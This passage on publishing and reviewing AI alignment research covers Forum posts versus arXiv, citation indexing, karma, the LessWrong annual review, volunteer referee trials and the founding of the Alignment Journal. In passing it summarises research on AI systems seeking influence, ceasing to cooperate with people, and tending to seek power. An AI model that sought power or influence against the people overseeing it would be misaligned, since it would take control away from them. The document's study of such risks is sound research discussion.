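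Forum readers could read the argument one section at a time and comment on each one. However, Google Scholar cannot index sections of one paper stored in separate files, so it could not have treated the sequence as one work even with the right tags. The arXiv version is one document with one title and one list of references. If a journal or conference later publishes a preprint, Scholar groups the versions together to improve the work's ranking, according to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*.

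dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists the arXiv paper under Hubinger's name for 2019. Its only entry for Hubinger in 2020 is *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which was a Forum post in May before it went on arXiv in December. The post on terminology that Carlsmith cited also dates from 2020, but it stayed on the Forum and is missing from dblp's list. Someone who used dblp to find out what Hubinger had written would therefore miss a post that a major report relied on.

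Christiano's *What failure looks like* came out less than three months before *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and, unlike that paper, became influential without a preprint. It describes two ways AI could go badly without a sudden takeover by a single machine. In one, society gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure and gradually loses control over what it can't. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually stop cooperating with people. The arXiv version of *Risks from Learned Optimization* cites the post by its Forum address, so the lack of a preprint did not prevent formal citation.

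An earlier case provides the best citation figures for work that moved from post to preprint. Scott Garrabrant wrote a post distinguishing several forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. David Manheim pushed to turn it into a paper, and they put it on arXiv in 2018. Other works cited it seven times in the first year and 50 more times by August 2022. Manheim thought the exposure had been very worthwhile.

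Those 57 citations show that a forum idea could reach the formal literature, but not how many citations it would have received as a post. Comparing the two works from 2019 doesn't answer that either. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had five authors and the definitions and structure of a paper, and it introduced a term that later writers had to attribute to someone. Christiano's post was a short informal argument by one person. Even if the two had been equally influential, Scholar would have recorded more of the paper's influence, because it doesn't count links. A fairer test would compare citations to a post before and after its author moved it to arXiv years later, although growing interest in AI would probably increase them anyway.

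### What 2,138 posts and 707 papers had in common

Jan Kirchner and colleagues, in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), tried to map the Forum and arXiv literature together. They collected 2,138 Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, taking many of the papers from existing reading lists. Their collection became the basis of the Alignment Research Dataset.

They used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts on similar subjects would have similar vectors. They then used a standard method, *k*-means, to sort the vectors into *k* groups. The method starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each vector *x* to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries to make the total

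Σⱼ Σ_{*x* in group *j*} ‖*x* − *μⱼ*‖²

as small as possible, where *μⱼ* is the centre of group *j*.

With *k* = 5, the groups were:

- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, about the basic concepts and mathematics
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that do not act on their own
- AI governance
- value alignment, about learning and respecting what people want

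Kirchner and colleagues found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv.

The number five should be treated with some caution, because *k*-means produces as many groups as the researcher requests. The division between venues may also partly reflect style. Forum posts tend to be informal, while papers tend to have abstracts and experiments, so a model trained on papers might group posts together for that reason. But the division is consistent with the Forum's origins in MIRI's work on foundations, and with the fact that applied researchers already had conferences that would take their papers.

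The first version of the data showed fewer arXiv papers after 2020, which surprised the researchers. They traced the fall to their reading lists, many of which nobody had updated since 2020 or earlier, and corrected the published dataset. They also trained a classifier on the collection that could recognise relevant papers they had missed. The researchers could copy the Forum's posts from one site but had to search all of arXiv for alignment papers, so the totals of 2,138 and 707 are a poor guide to how much of the field's work appeared in each place.

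A more recent count, from 2026, found that the main AI conferences accepted nine safety papers for 2019 and 954 for 2026. Organisations or funders that the compilers associated with AI safety had supported five of the 2019 papers (56%) but only 150 of the 2026 papers (16%). The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, so it can't show whether conferences have overtaken the Forum. But it suggests that most people now writing safety papers come from outside the community that built the Forum, and they are the researchers most likely to miss work that Scholar doesn't list.

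### The case for putting posts on arXiv

In August 2022, a researcher argued on the Forum that many of its posts should also be on arXiv. There they would appear in Google Scholar and reach people who followed arXiv through mailing lists and recommendation sites. Visible citations would attract more readers and then more citations. A preprint would also protect the author's credit, since someone could otherwise add a little to a post and claim the whole idea. If everything went well, submission would take less than an hour and sometimes only require turning the post into a PDF. First-time authors might need an endorsement from someone who had already published there.

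Nanda tried the easy method with a post, written with Tom Lieberum, on "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it because they did not accept blog posts. Nanda also paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, and the moderators rejected that version without giving a reason. One arXiv moderator had apparently liked the analysis, and an expanded paper appeared on arXiv in January 2023 and at the ICLR conference that year. The moderators had therefore turned away good work, although it may still have looked too much like a blog post when they rejected it.

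Experiences with submitting to arXiv varied. One author had 28 papers there, had never had a problem with moderation, and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit, but had never posted in computer science. Another commenter thought that moderators were hostile to independent researchers without PhDs. Manheim had no trouble posting without an affiliation, even with a paper that Manheim later considered too poor for arXiv. Someone else hired help to turn a long series of posts about brain-like AI into a PDF. The moderators rejected it, possibly because of its layout, casual tone or funny pictures, and the author put it on another repository, OSF.

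Authors who had converted their work gave much higher estimates of the effort than an hour.

| Original work | Time on the original | Cost of making a preprint |
|---|---|---|
| The post on Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 hours of comments and discussion | About 100 hours, shared by several people |
| A conceptual post | Probably under 20 hours | 89 hours for its author and 20–60 for a collaborator |
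| A large project to model AI risks | At least 1,000 hours, probably nearer 3,000 | A few dozen hours and a couple of thousand dollars for editing |

The conceptual post took 109 to 149 hours to convert, at least five times as long as it had taken to write. Some of this work improved the post, because the authors added text, figures and citations, but they thought that making the style more scholarly and struggling with margins had added nothing. The estimate of under an hour is realistic for a post that already looks like a paper, but converting an informal argument amounts to a second project, and the author has to decide whether to take it on.

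Dan Hendrycks, the former newsletter contributor, strongly supported putting the best posts on arXiv but wanted a high threshold. He suggested as a rule of thumb that a post that had taken less than 300 hours probably did not belong there. Moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and Hendrycks did not want alignment researchers to annoy the moderators. Whether the Goodhart paper would meet his threshold depends on which hours count. The writing took far less than 300 hours, but Manheim said that the earlier thinking and discussion had taken much more. A 300-hour minimum for writing alone would have excluded the paper, which others went on to cite 57 times.

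Some people doubted that authors needed arXiv. One commenter pointed out that web searches for AI safety topics already put LessWrong and the Forum at the top, and that PDFs were less convenient to read. This is a good argument for readers who use web search and are happy to rely on a forum, but not for those who search only academic indexes or would take the same text more seriously without LessWrong's name on it. A few authors also preferred a small audience because they feared that some of their ideas would speed up AI development.

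Posting a PDF on the author's own website is an easier option that these discussions rarely mention. Google Scholar accepts such PDFs if they have a large title, the authors' names below it and a list of references, and it normally finds them within several weeks. The author avoids arXiv's moderators but loses its numbered versions and the readers who browse it. If the Forum added the right tags to every post, authors would not need to post PDFs themselves. Adding the tags would almost certainly take a developer less time than the 89 hours one author spent on a single conversion.

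### arXiv's 2025 rule and the laboratories' blogs

On 31 October 2025, arXiv made it harder to post some of this work in its computer science section. Moderators now consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, and authors must send proof (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv said it was receiving more of these papers than it could manage.

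The rule affects surveys and long arguments, which the Forum was unusually willing to publish, but not new theorems or experiments. Peter Hase and Owen Shen's review of 70 interpretability papers would now need to be accepted by a journal or conference before it could go on arXiv. The researcher who made the case for arXiv in 2022 also listed Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* and Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive as works that should be there. A moderator could now reasonably call either of them a position paper. Ngo and Cotra would then have to find willing referees before posting a preprint, and this sort of work had lacked referees before 2018. Because the Alignment Journal requires submissions to be preprints already, researchers who write reviews could end up using another server.

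Staff at AI laboratories can also publish on their employers' blogs, without going through referees or arXiv's moderators. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites at least three items from Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, including a tool for auditing models and a 2026 piece, co-written by Kirchner, on automated researchers. It also cites the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and a short note posted on the Forum and LessWrong. One reference list can't show how common this is, but it shows that some researchers cite a laboratory's web page much as they would a preprint.

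Laboratory staff gain the most from laboratory blogs. They can publish as soon as their employer agrees, at any length, and the employer's name attracts readers who have never heard of them. Independent researchers can't publish there, and people who read only those blogs won't come across their work. On the Forum, a post by an independent member appears in the same list as one from Anthropic, and readers can vote on both and post objections underneath. A laboratory's blog post is listed and discussed this way only if someone also posts it on the Forum.

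Academics and policy analysts can find forum research more easily once it is on arXiv. Authors with a university address or experienced co-authors can post there most easily. Independent authors have to find an endorsement, formatting help and sometimes money themselves. Their work may also be missing from search tools built by following citations, such as the database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*.

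## Judging research without referees

Someone who finds a Forum post through a search has to decide whether to believe it. Besides the text, the page has only a karma score and any comments from readers.

### What a score can show

People may upvote a post because they think it is correct, important or well written, or just because they are glad it exists. LessWrong's editors featured issue 13 of the newsletter mainly for that last reason. A post's score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. It also doesn't show how many people approved, because votes differ in weight. A score of 26 could come from 26 newcomers or from two strong votes by people with 100,000 karma each.

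Low scores are no easier to interpret. *The Perils of Popularity*, a 2024 LessWrong post meant as a critical examination of the site's discussions, had a score of −24 and three comments. Readers may have downvoted it because they thought it was badly argued or because they disliked being criticised.

Comments can be much more informative, since a commenter can point to the step in an argument that fails. But many posts get none. Several authors described this problem in replies to Adam Shimi's *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021). Charlie Steiner had never received feedback on one post. Gordon Worley had proposed a method for choosing safety research and couldn't tell whether readers disagreed with it, found it too obvious to discuss, or ignored it for some other reason.

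Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about when advanced AI might arrive, presumed that karma showed how much people liked a post. He concluded that reviewers should start with the posts with the most karma, because flaws in those mattered most. This treats karma as a measure of influence, and it is probably a better measure of influence than of quality.

Timing also distorts the score. In 2023, one critic of the Forum complained that people vote on a post within a few days of publication, often after reading little more than the title. A scientific paper, by contrast, collects citations over years from people who found a use for it. The critic wanted the Forum to rank posts by recent links from other posts and by ratings that came with full reviews. LessWrong's Raymond Arnold published a count of such links that December, but votes still determined the score.

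### The annual review

LessWrong started an annual review in November 2019, in which users reassess posts that are one to two years old. By then, the initial excitement has faded and flaws have had time to appear. LessWrong describes the review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It also covers Alignment Forum posts crossposted to LessWrong.

The process has changed a little from year to year, but usually works like this:

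1. For two weeks, users cast preliminary votes. A post with two such votes goes forward.
2. For four weeks, users write reviews and argue about them. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote.
3. For two weeks, users vote on the posts that remain.
4. The team publishes the ranking and a selection of the best posts. It printed the selections from the first three rounds as books, and now displays the top 50 from each year on a "Best of LessWrong" page.

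The final vote is quadratic, which means that everyone gets the same budget of points and the number of points a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength. Suppose it is exactly the square. A user who values each unit of support for post *i* at *uᵢ* wants to choose votes *vᵢ* that maximise Σ *uᵢvᵢ* while keeping Σ *vᵢ*² within the budget. The best choice is to make each *vᵢ* proportional to *uᵢ*, so the votes show how much the user cares about each post. If the points used were proportional to the vote's strength instead, the user would do best to put the whole budget on one favourite.

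According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), voters had 500 points and could rate a post "good" (+1), "important" (+4) or "extremely important" (+9). They could also vote against posts. Only the ranking matters, so voters use the fewest points to express a preference when their votes average zero. If each vote used exactly the square of its value in points, votes of 4 and 0 on two posts would use 16 points, while 2 and −2 would express the same difference with 8. This tactic might explain why so many posts received a few small negative votes.

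Every voter gets the same 500-point budget, but for the 2023 and 2024 posts, the organisers multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, which depends on karma. A +9 from someone with 100,000 karma counted as 117, while a +9 from a newcomer counted as 9. In the discussion under *Are we full of bullshit?*, which opened the round for 2024 posts, one user objected that the budget itself favoured very active people, because someone who had read only a few of the posts could hardly spend 500 points on them.

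*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) give these figures for the two latest rounds:

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| Displayed as the best of the year | 50 | 50 |

The nominations narrowed the field much more than the reviews did. Users nominated about 14% of the 2024 posts, and about 4% went on to get a review and a positive total. This leaves each reviewer with about two posts on average, a manageable number. But a single review is a low threshold. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* suggested that anyone who knew of an existing response to a post could write a short review linking to it and giving its main point.

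Most voters also judged few posts. Of the 363 people who voted on the 2024 posts, only 135 cast six or more votes. The other 228 can have had little influence on how most of the 196 posts compared. A journal's referees are supposed to influence the editor's decision, but RobertM, who announced the results, noted that not many reviews had influenced his own voting, though he praised several. If that was also true of other voters, the ranking mainly recorded what people already thought of the posts a year later, which is still worth knowing.

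The delay helps because reviewers can report what happened next. In one review in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)*, an author explains that a paper's negative results about interpretability led the team to give up that line of work a few months later. No referee could have known this before publication. The organisers encouraged such reviews with prizes of $50 to $200, which went to 31 of the 227 reviews of 2022 posts.

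### A post that its author rewrote

Alex Turner's work on power-seeking shows how much the annual review could contribute, and what it could miss. Many alignment researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power whatever their goals, since power helps with almost any goal. In a Forum post from December 2019, Turner tried to prove a version of this using Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards that depend on the states it visits.

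Suppose an agent can go left, to one final state, or right, to a junction that leads to two others, and only the final state matters. If each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, going right is best for two-thirds of possible goals, and it also leaves more choices open. Turner measured the power of a position by the reward an agent could attain from it, averaged over many possible goals.

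The original post claimed, without any conditions, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the results behind this claim, and Turner quickly amended the post. A year later, Turner rewrote the whole post for the annual review and described the changes in *2019 Review Rewrite* (2020). Turner had found a counterexample to the general claim by then, and the new version gave conditions under which the claim holds.

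Turner also changed the main term, "instrumentally convergent", which researchers used for behaviour that helps with many goals. Andrew Critch had asked what was converging, since an optimal policy is just optimal and doesn't approach anything. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental", even though the older term was familiar enough to have its own Wikipedia page.

Kosoy and Shah had already found the error without the annual review, but the review gave Turner a reason to rebuild the post instead of leaving a correction attached to it. It also brought a substantial critique from John Wentworth, who accepted the definition of power but objected that an MDP treats the state of the whole world as a single object with no parts. In a strategy game, for example, a player can build or destroy almost anything given time, so the long-run outcome depends mostly on a few totals, such as the amount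 of money available, and players with different aims will compete for them. Wentworth thought a theory should explain which features of a world produce such bottlenecks.

Turner agreed that the theorems needed this sort of complement, and wrote that academic referees rarely showed such a clear grasp of the work. But the paper version also received two very positive reviews and one very negative one from NeurIPS, and Turner fixed real shortcomings that the negative review identified. Turner also didn't plan to send the argument to sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun until the paper had passed peer review. The annual review had helped improve the work, but Turner evidently did not expect it to persuade people outside the community.

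In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of the post, now titled *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner now thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training, and expected it to harm readers' intuitions. The published criticisms had improved the theorem and its explanation, but they hadn't led Turner to this objection by the end of the review. Conference referees might have missed it too, since they would mostly have checked whether the theorem was correct and new.

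### Three volunteer referees

In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began a trial of something closer to peer review. Shimi had noticed that people tended to comment on posts close to their own research, or to write about ideas a post had given them. They wanted to find out how much more useful feedback they could give if they treated reviewing as part of their job. They also wondered whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, given how different their approaches were. They hoped to write guidelines for an official Forum process. The LessWrong team supported the trial but did not run it.

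They asked Forum readers to suggest posts, because their own choices would favour subjects they were comfortable with. They would consider any research output on the Forum, but not podcast transcripts or pointers to surveys. Five people replied, each proposing at least one of their own posts. Wentworth offered five and asked reviewers to attack them. He didn't want this to be the normal response to exploratory work, but he thought an author who was confident in an idea should be able to ask for it, and that readers should trust a post more if it survived. Shimi similarly suggested that authors could request a review of polished work and get a label showing it had been reviewed.

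Collman was more cautious about research agendas, which describe work someone hopes to do. Early criticism could save a lot of wasted effort, but it might also push researchers towards plans that were easy to justify.

The first report, Shimi's *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, was about a post in which Kokotajlo asked what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing power. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. Kokotajlo described five possible systems, including one that would play every game in a large online library and also learn from text across the internet, and argued that anyone who found these scenarios convincing should expect transformative AI earlier than in Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast.

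The report begins with a summary, so that the author can check whether the reviewers understood. It then asks whether the post succeeds on its own assumptions, whether it matters to the field if those assumptions are true, and what work should follow. The reviewers found the scenarios worrying and the basic argument sound, but thought readers had to consult the references for too many details. Their main criticism was that Kokotajlo had assumed without argument that such an enormous increase in computing power could happen soon. They admitted they hadn't studied Cotra's full report.

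Kokotajlo replied under the review that he was honoured, but had not made this assumption and didn't believe it. His argument was about how to spread probability. Cotra had given a 50% chance that 12 or fewer extra orders of magnitude would be enough, and Kokotajlo thought it was more like 80%. If the probabilities within those 12 keep their relative sizes, each one grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A forecaster who had put 15% on the first six orders of magnitude would now put 24% on them, and six might be achievable fairly soon.

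Shimi conceded that the reviewers had misread part of the post, but still didn't see why an explanation of how to make a product for a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be made for a million. Another commenter used two coin tosses to show why the probabilities might not all grow together. You score 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Scaling up the remaining chances in proportion gives 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% each, because the second coin doesn't affect whether you scored 1.

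Kokotajlo answered that the new information had also ruled out half the ways of scoring 1, so the ordinary rule still worked if one divided the possibilities finely enough. He then restated the commenter's view as the claim that evidence against needing more than 12 orders of magnitude might also count against some of the ways six would be enough. He said that this made "a fair amount of sense", although he still disagreed about the size of the effect. The discussion prompted by the referees' mistake made the central disagreement much clearer than either the post or the report had.

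The correction reached fewer readers than the report did. In January 2023 Arnold included the report among the highlights of that year's annual review. Kokotajlo objected again, and Arnold agreed that the main criticism was unfair and admitted not having read more of the exchange beneath it. Kokotajlo still supported rewarding the three reviewers. At a journal, an editor would normally have sent the author's reply back to the referees, and the mistake might have been corrected before publication. Here it stayed in the text, and readers had to read through a long comment thread to learn that the author had answered it.

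Perret wrote the second report, published on 6 June 2021, about a research agenda by Abram Demski. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms in roughly the way people learn a language, without having a perfect standard to copy. People's feedback would be unreliable, and so would their feedback about the feedback. Perret objected that language was an awkward example because it has no single correct use. Journalists and novelists, for instance, follow different norms. Perret also recommended moving a technical section at the end into its own post. Another criticism was that Demski hadn't shown why the agenda's requirements were critical to safety, although a later post had addressed this.

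Some readers worried about authors' feelings. One pointed out that academic referees usually write in private, whereas a Forum author's friends would read a public review. If reviewers could publish a harsh review without the author's permission, people might stop posting unfinished ideas. A member of the project thought reviews should be public but agreed that authors should at least get a warning. The problem had not come up with the first two reports, because the reviewers had asked people what they wanted reviewed.

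The trial had taken almost 16 weeks to produce two reports, for a site that published more than one post a day. It did not lead to an official Forum process. The most likely reason is that careful reviews took a lot of work and brought little reward, which was also Arnold's reason for offering prizes. The trial showed that such reports were possible, but three volunteers with their own research to do could hardly write them regularly.

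### The disagreement of January 2023

Oliver Habryka wrote *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023) to attract more reviewers to the annual review. Many people, including Shah and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, had apparently told Habryka that the field needed better review. Habryka hesitated to set up anything official because shared standards would be hard to create and because Habryka lacked the time to maintain a new institution. Alignment was "preparadigmatic", meaning researchers did not yet agree on the basic questions or on what would count as an answer. The annual review could serve as a test, since it already existed, many of its voters worked on alignment, and users had nominated 88 Forum posts that year.

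Shah replied that his view was more mixed than Habryka had suggested. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated their conclusions without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect them to. He wanted reviewers to examine the details, but thought they would repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. In his experience, commenters on the two sites were not very good at examining details, and few knew enough machine learning to judge those of a paper in that field. Shlegeris agreed in one sentence, without giving reasons of his own.

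Someone suggested dividing each review into two parts, one on the importance of the work and one on its details. Shah answered that academic referees officially cover both but spend most of their effort on the details. They can judge importance quickly because their field has already decided which problems matter. Alignment researchers hadn't, so their reviewers would have to argue about importance every time. This supports Habryka's reason for caution and suggests that better instructions for reviewers would only partly solve the problem.

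Another commenter pointed out that a reviewer can help without being better than the author, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose an author misses 30% of the flaws in a draft and a reviewer misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 12%. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The 12% figure also depends heavily on independence, and two people who learned the subject from the same essays may well overlook the same things, in which case the second reader adds little.

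Arnold found Shah's position self-defeating. Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, he argued, so they could write good reviews themselves. Reviewers could choose what kind of review to write for the annual review, and one careful review was useful even if nobody else wrote one. Only one or two of the five leading posts seemed to him to have the faults Shah had described. The site could publish a popular but controversial post with short statements of disagreement from other researchers. But Arnold accepted that reviewing might be a poor use of Shah's and Shlegeris's time.

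Shah responded that he had written several detailed reviews as comments in the previous six months, but more often sent feedback on papers privately to their authors. Making it public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He doubted that other readers would get much from it. He thought everyone already knew that the field was divided over which work was valuable, so he saw no need for a process to show it. He could see more use in identifying which technical claims were in dispute.

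When Arnold asked why details mattered so much, Shah said that a good technical review shows readers where the evidence is stronger or weaker than it first appears. He compared this to AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. A review lets the reader act as the judge instead of having to find the flaws alone, as the opponent in the debate does. Arnold thought detailed reviews might be most useful soon after publication, and that broader judgements could wait for the annual review.

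Habryka and Shah seem to have been right about the obstacles. The main one was that few people could check technical work, and those who could had better uses for their time. But Shah seems to have been too pessimistic about the site, since he and Kosoy had found the error in Turner's theorem by reading a Forum post and had told the author. Arnold was right that nothing prevented such reviews, but people also needed a reason to write them. Someone in the same thread proposed paying reviewers.

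### Does prestige sustain itself?

If few people examine the details, readers have to rely more on reputation. Critics worry that this becomes circular, because respected people decide what good research is and newcomers earn respect by agreeing with them. In the 2023 discussion, the critic who wanted to rank posts by links thought the Forum's selectivity reinforced an echo chamber, but admitted that this opinion came partly from seeing their own posts left out. Another researcher feared alignment would divide into cliques whose members felt good about their work and ignored outsiders' concerns.

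The voting system contains a feedback loop. Users gain karma from other people's votes, and karma gives their own votes more weight. In recent annual reviews, it has also given more weight to their judgements of the year's best work. But the effect weakens quickly, since 100 times as much karma only about doubles an established user's strong vote. Informal respect has no such limit, and it also influences who is invited to join the Forum. Unlike referees at many machine-learning conferences, voters can see who wrote each post.

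The response to Turner's theorem is a useful test. One reader pointed out that Turner could have presented the same mathematics as good news, since agents that do best by keeping their options open might avoid irreversible changes. The reader suspected that people would have readily accepted that version and felt reassured, whereas they felt that Turner's version confirmed their fears. Turner replied that the two readings weren't equivalent, since an agent that keeps its options open early on still uses them up in the end. But Turner agreed that the theorem shouldn't change people's minds too much, partly because it was about optimal policies. The community had welcomed a formal result that agreed with what many of its members already believed, and Turner later decided that it had little practical relevance.

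The same case is also evidence against the charge. Kosoy, Shah and Wentworth all criticised the work openly, and Turner thanked them for it. The post now opens with Turner's own warning. People who cared only about agreement would not have behaved like this, although an established researcher can admit a mistake more safely than a newcomer.

The voting results are similarly ambiguous. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first annual review. When the team opened the second round to others, it compared the two groups and found no major differences in the top ten or so posts, or in the top 40 to 50. This suggests that high-karma users were not imposing a ranking that everyone else rejected, but the groups would also agree if newcomers learned what to admire from senior members. Joe Carlsmith took first place among the 2024 posts and wrote six of the top 50, which could reflect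 exceptional writing or good writing helped by his reputation.

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the AI safety community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other, so outsiders who wanted to assess its claims also needed to understand its culture. This account is plausible, and the Forum's membership rules are a good example. But a qualitative study like this can't show how often readers accepted weak work because of the writer's prestige. To find that out, someone could ask researchers to rate the same posts with and without bylines.

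Defenders can also reply that academic fields have prestige too, and that their referees often come from the same small circle as the authors. This is true, but an academic editor can at least choose a referee who disagrees with the author. On the Forum, such a critic has to volunteer, as some do. In the round for 2024 posts, voters disagreed most with the reviewer Zack Davis, and RobertM thanked him for it. At least one of Davis's reviews was among the few that influenced RobertM's vote.

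One person discussing a possible alignment review worried that a public ranking would make the problem worse, because researchers' jobs and funding might depend on their place in it and people might become too anxious to take part. That person preferred something more like a survey of the year's work. A survey would avoid declaring a winner, but readers would still need the detailed reviews Shah had asked for to know which results to trust.

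### AI-written submissions

By 2025 language models could produce a fluent alignment essay in seconds, which made it harder for moderators to decide which newcomers deserved a closer look. Before then, good prose had usually been a sign that somebody had spent time on an essay, even if the argument was wrong.

In March 2025 the LessWrong team published a policy on writing with language models. Authors could use AI for help if they put in substantial work of their own, which meant, as a rough guide, at least one minute for every 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

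Moderators can't see how long an author worked on a post or what the author understood, so they have to judge mainly from the text. Style is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether the research is sound, and authors can disguise it. A moderator who is strict about style may also reject a newcomer who had a good idea and used a language model to improve their English.

The policy did not stop the surge of AI-generated submissions that forced the moderators to rebuild their tools in 2025. Even before people could generate a plausible research post without doing any research, the team had thought that explaining every decision on Forum submissions would be too much work.

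## The case for a peer-reviewed journal, from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 launch

Moderators and volunteer reviewers could check alignment research only in their spare time. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) proposed giving this work to editors and referees, and began with two complaints about how the field published.

The first problem was poor feedback. Referees at a big conference such as NeurIPS would probably comment on a paper's machine learning without considering alignment in depth, and work like *Logical Induction* was hard to get into a conference at all. Authors who posted on arXiv or the Forum rarely got comments as thorough as a referee's report. Researchers criticised each other's drafts in private Google documents, but newcomers had nobody to send theirs to, and other readers never saw the criticism.

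The second complaint was that reviewed results were scattered. People kept up with the field by following particular researchers and reading the Forum, which made it easy to stick with the first approach they came across.

The proposed journal would have an editor from each big laboratory and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one referee for each paper would come from a different part of alignment. Authors would have to explain how the work helped align AI and, in a separate document, whether publishing it was dangerous. The journal would publish each paper with its reviews and the reviewers' names. The proposer thought anonymity was hopeless in a small field because, as a doctoral student, they had learned to recognise most of the referees who knew enough to examine a paper closely.

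### Objections in 2021

Several commenters opposed the idea, or at least opposed trying it yet. One had published a few physics papers and had received only one useful referee comment, which pointed out a typo in an equation. The other comments were about whether the papers deserved to be published. This commenter later became more hopeful, partly because people might work harder if asked to review a particular paper than if openly invited to comment. Another had received better feedback on AI safety ideas from informal discussion than from specialised journals in other fields.

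A journal on artificial general intelligence that had published some safety work was also a discouraging precedent. One commenter had heard safety researchers say that a paper published there was probably not worth reading, and that people sent work there when they couldn't get it into "a real conference".

The most detailed objection was about prestige. This commenter argued that a journal mainly certifies work, and that the value of its certification depends on its reputation. Safety papers were getting into the big AI conferences more easily, and their authors would become sympathetic referees the next year. A new journal would compete with those conferences for papers while giving authors less prestige. Someone else worried that a journal would isolate alignment from the rest of AI research.

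The commenter expected the balance to change within about three years, and suggested conditions for starting a journal, most of which should hold:

- The field publishes three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference did in 2021.
- About three tenured professors at leading universities who are committed to alignment want to be editors, along with three sympathetic professors who have around 10,000 citations each.
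- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into the leading AI venues. The commenter put the number in 2021 at about two.
- There is more than a 20% chance that somebody else will start a worse journal within three years.

The field has grown since then, and the main AI conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. This growth could also weaken the case for a journal, because those papers already had a place to be published. The third condition is the best test of whether a journal is needed, but it is hard to check because rejected papers seldom leave a public record.

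### The founders' view of forums

The person who proposed the journal in 2021 did not want to build or run it, and Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay took on that work in 2026. Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, had compiled the 2020 bibliographic database with Deibel. MacKinlay had been a research scientist at Australia's national information technology laboratory. They announced the Alignment Journal early that year and described it as a bet that a small organisation could give authors citations, permanent records and paid reviewers without the usual delays.

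In detailed plans for the Alignment Journal that April, they accepted that forums distribute work extremely fast and that a few pieces attract deep scrutiny. But they called the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and thought that only the most popular work could count on expert review. A funder or an academic in a neighbouring field cannot easily tell whether anyone competent has checked a post. Universities also give experts little credit for time spent on informal comments.

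The founders chose a journal over a conference, although conferences dominate machine learning. They wanted to publish throughout the year, recruit reviewers from other disciplines and avoid organising an event. Conferences often draw reviewers from the people who submitted papers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) similarly replaced its single yearly deadline with year-round submissions on 29 October 2026, but kept the conference where authors present their papers. Its organisers had found that assigning every reviewer at once meant choosing people for their availability more than their expertise.

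### Two trial runs

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in August and September 2024, and the organisers published nine of its papers the following year. Proceedings of ILIAD reports that they received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and that the overall quality was good. But the process took more than eight months, and they thought it should take at most two. They had also assigned reviewers at random from among the authors, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

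For the next conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered to pay reviewers. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a review summary (then called a "reviewer abstract"), a reader's guide published with the paper. Papers had an average of 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, so the total was about $850 per paper, including the $100 for the summary.

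The organisers were very pleased with the summaries. Authors and reviewers hardly quarrelled over the wording, though the organisers had expected them to. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors' replies after the conference. The organisers suspected that pay should depend on the whole conversation, but the conference deadline might also explain the prompt first reports.

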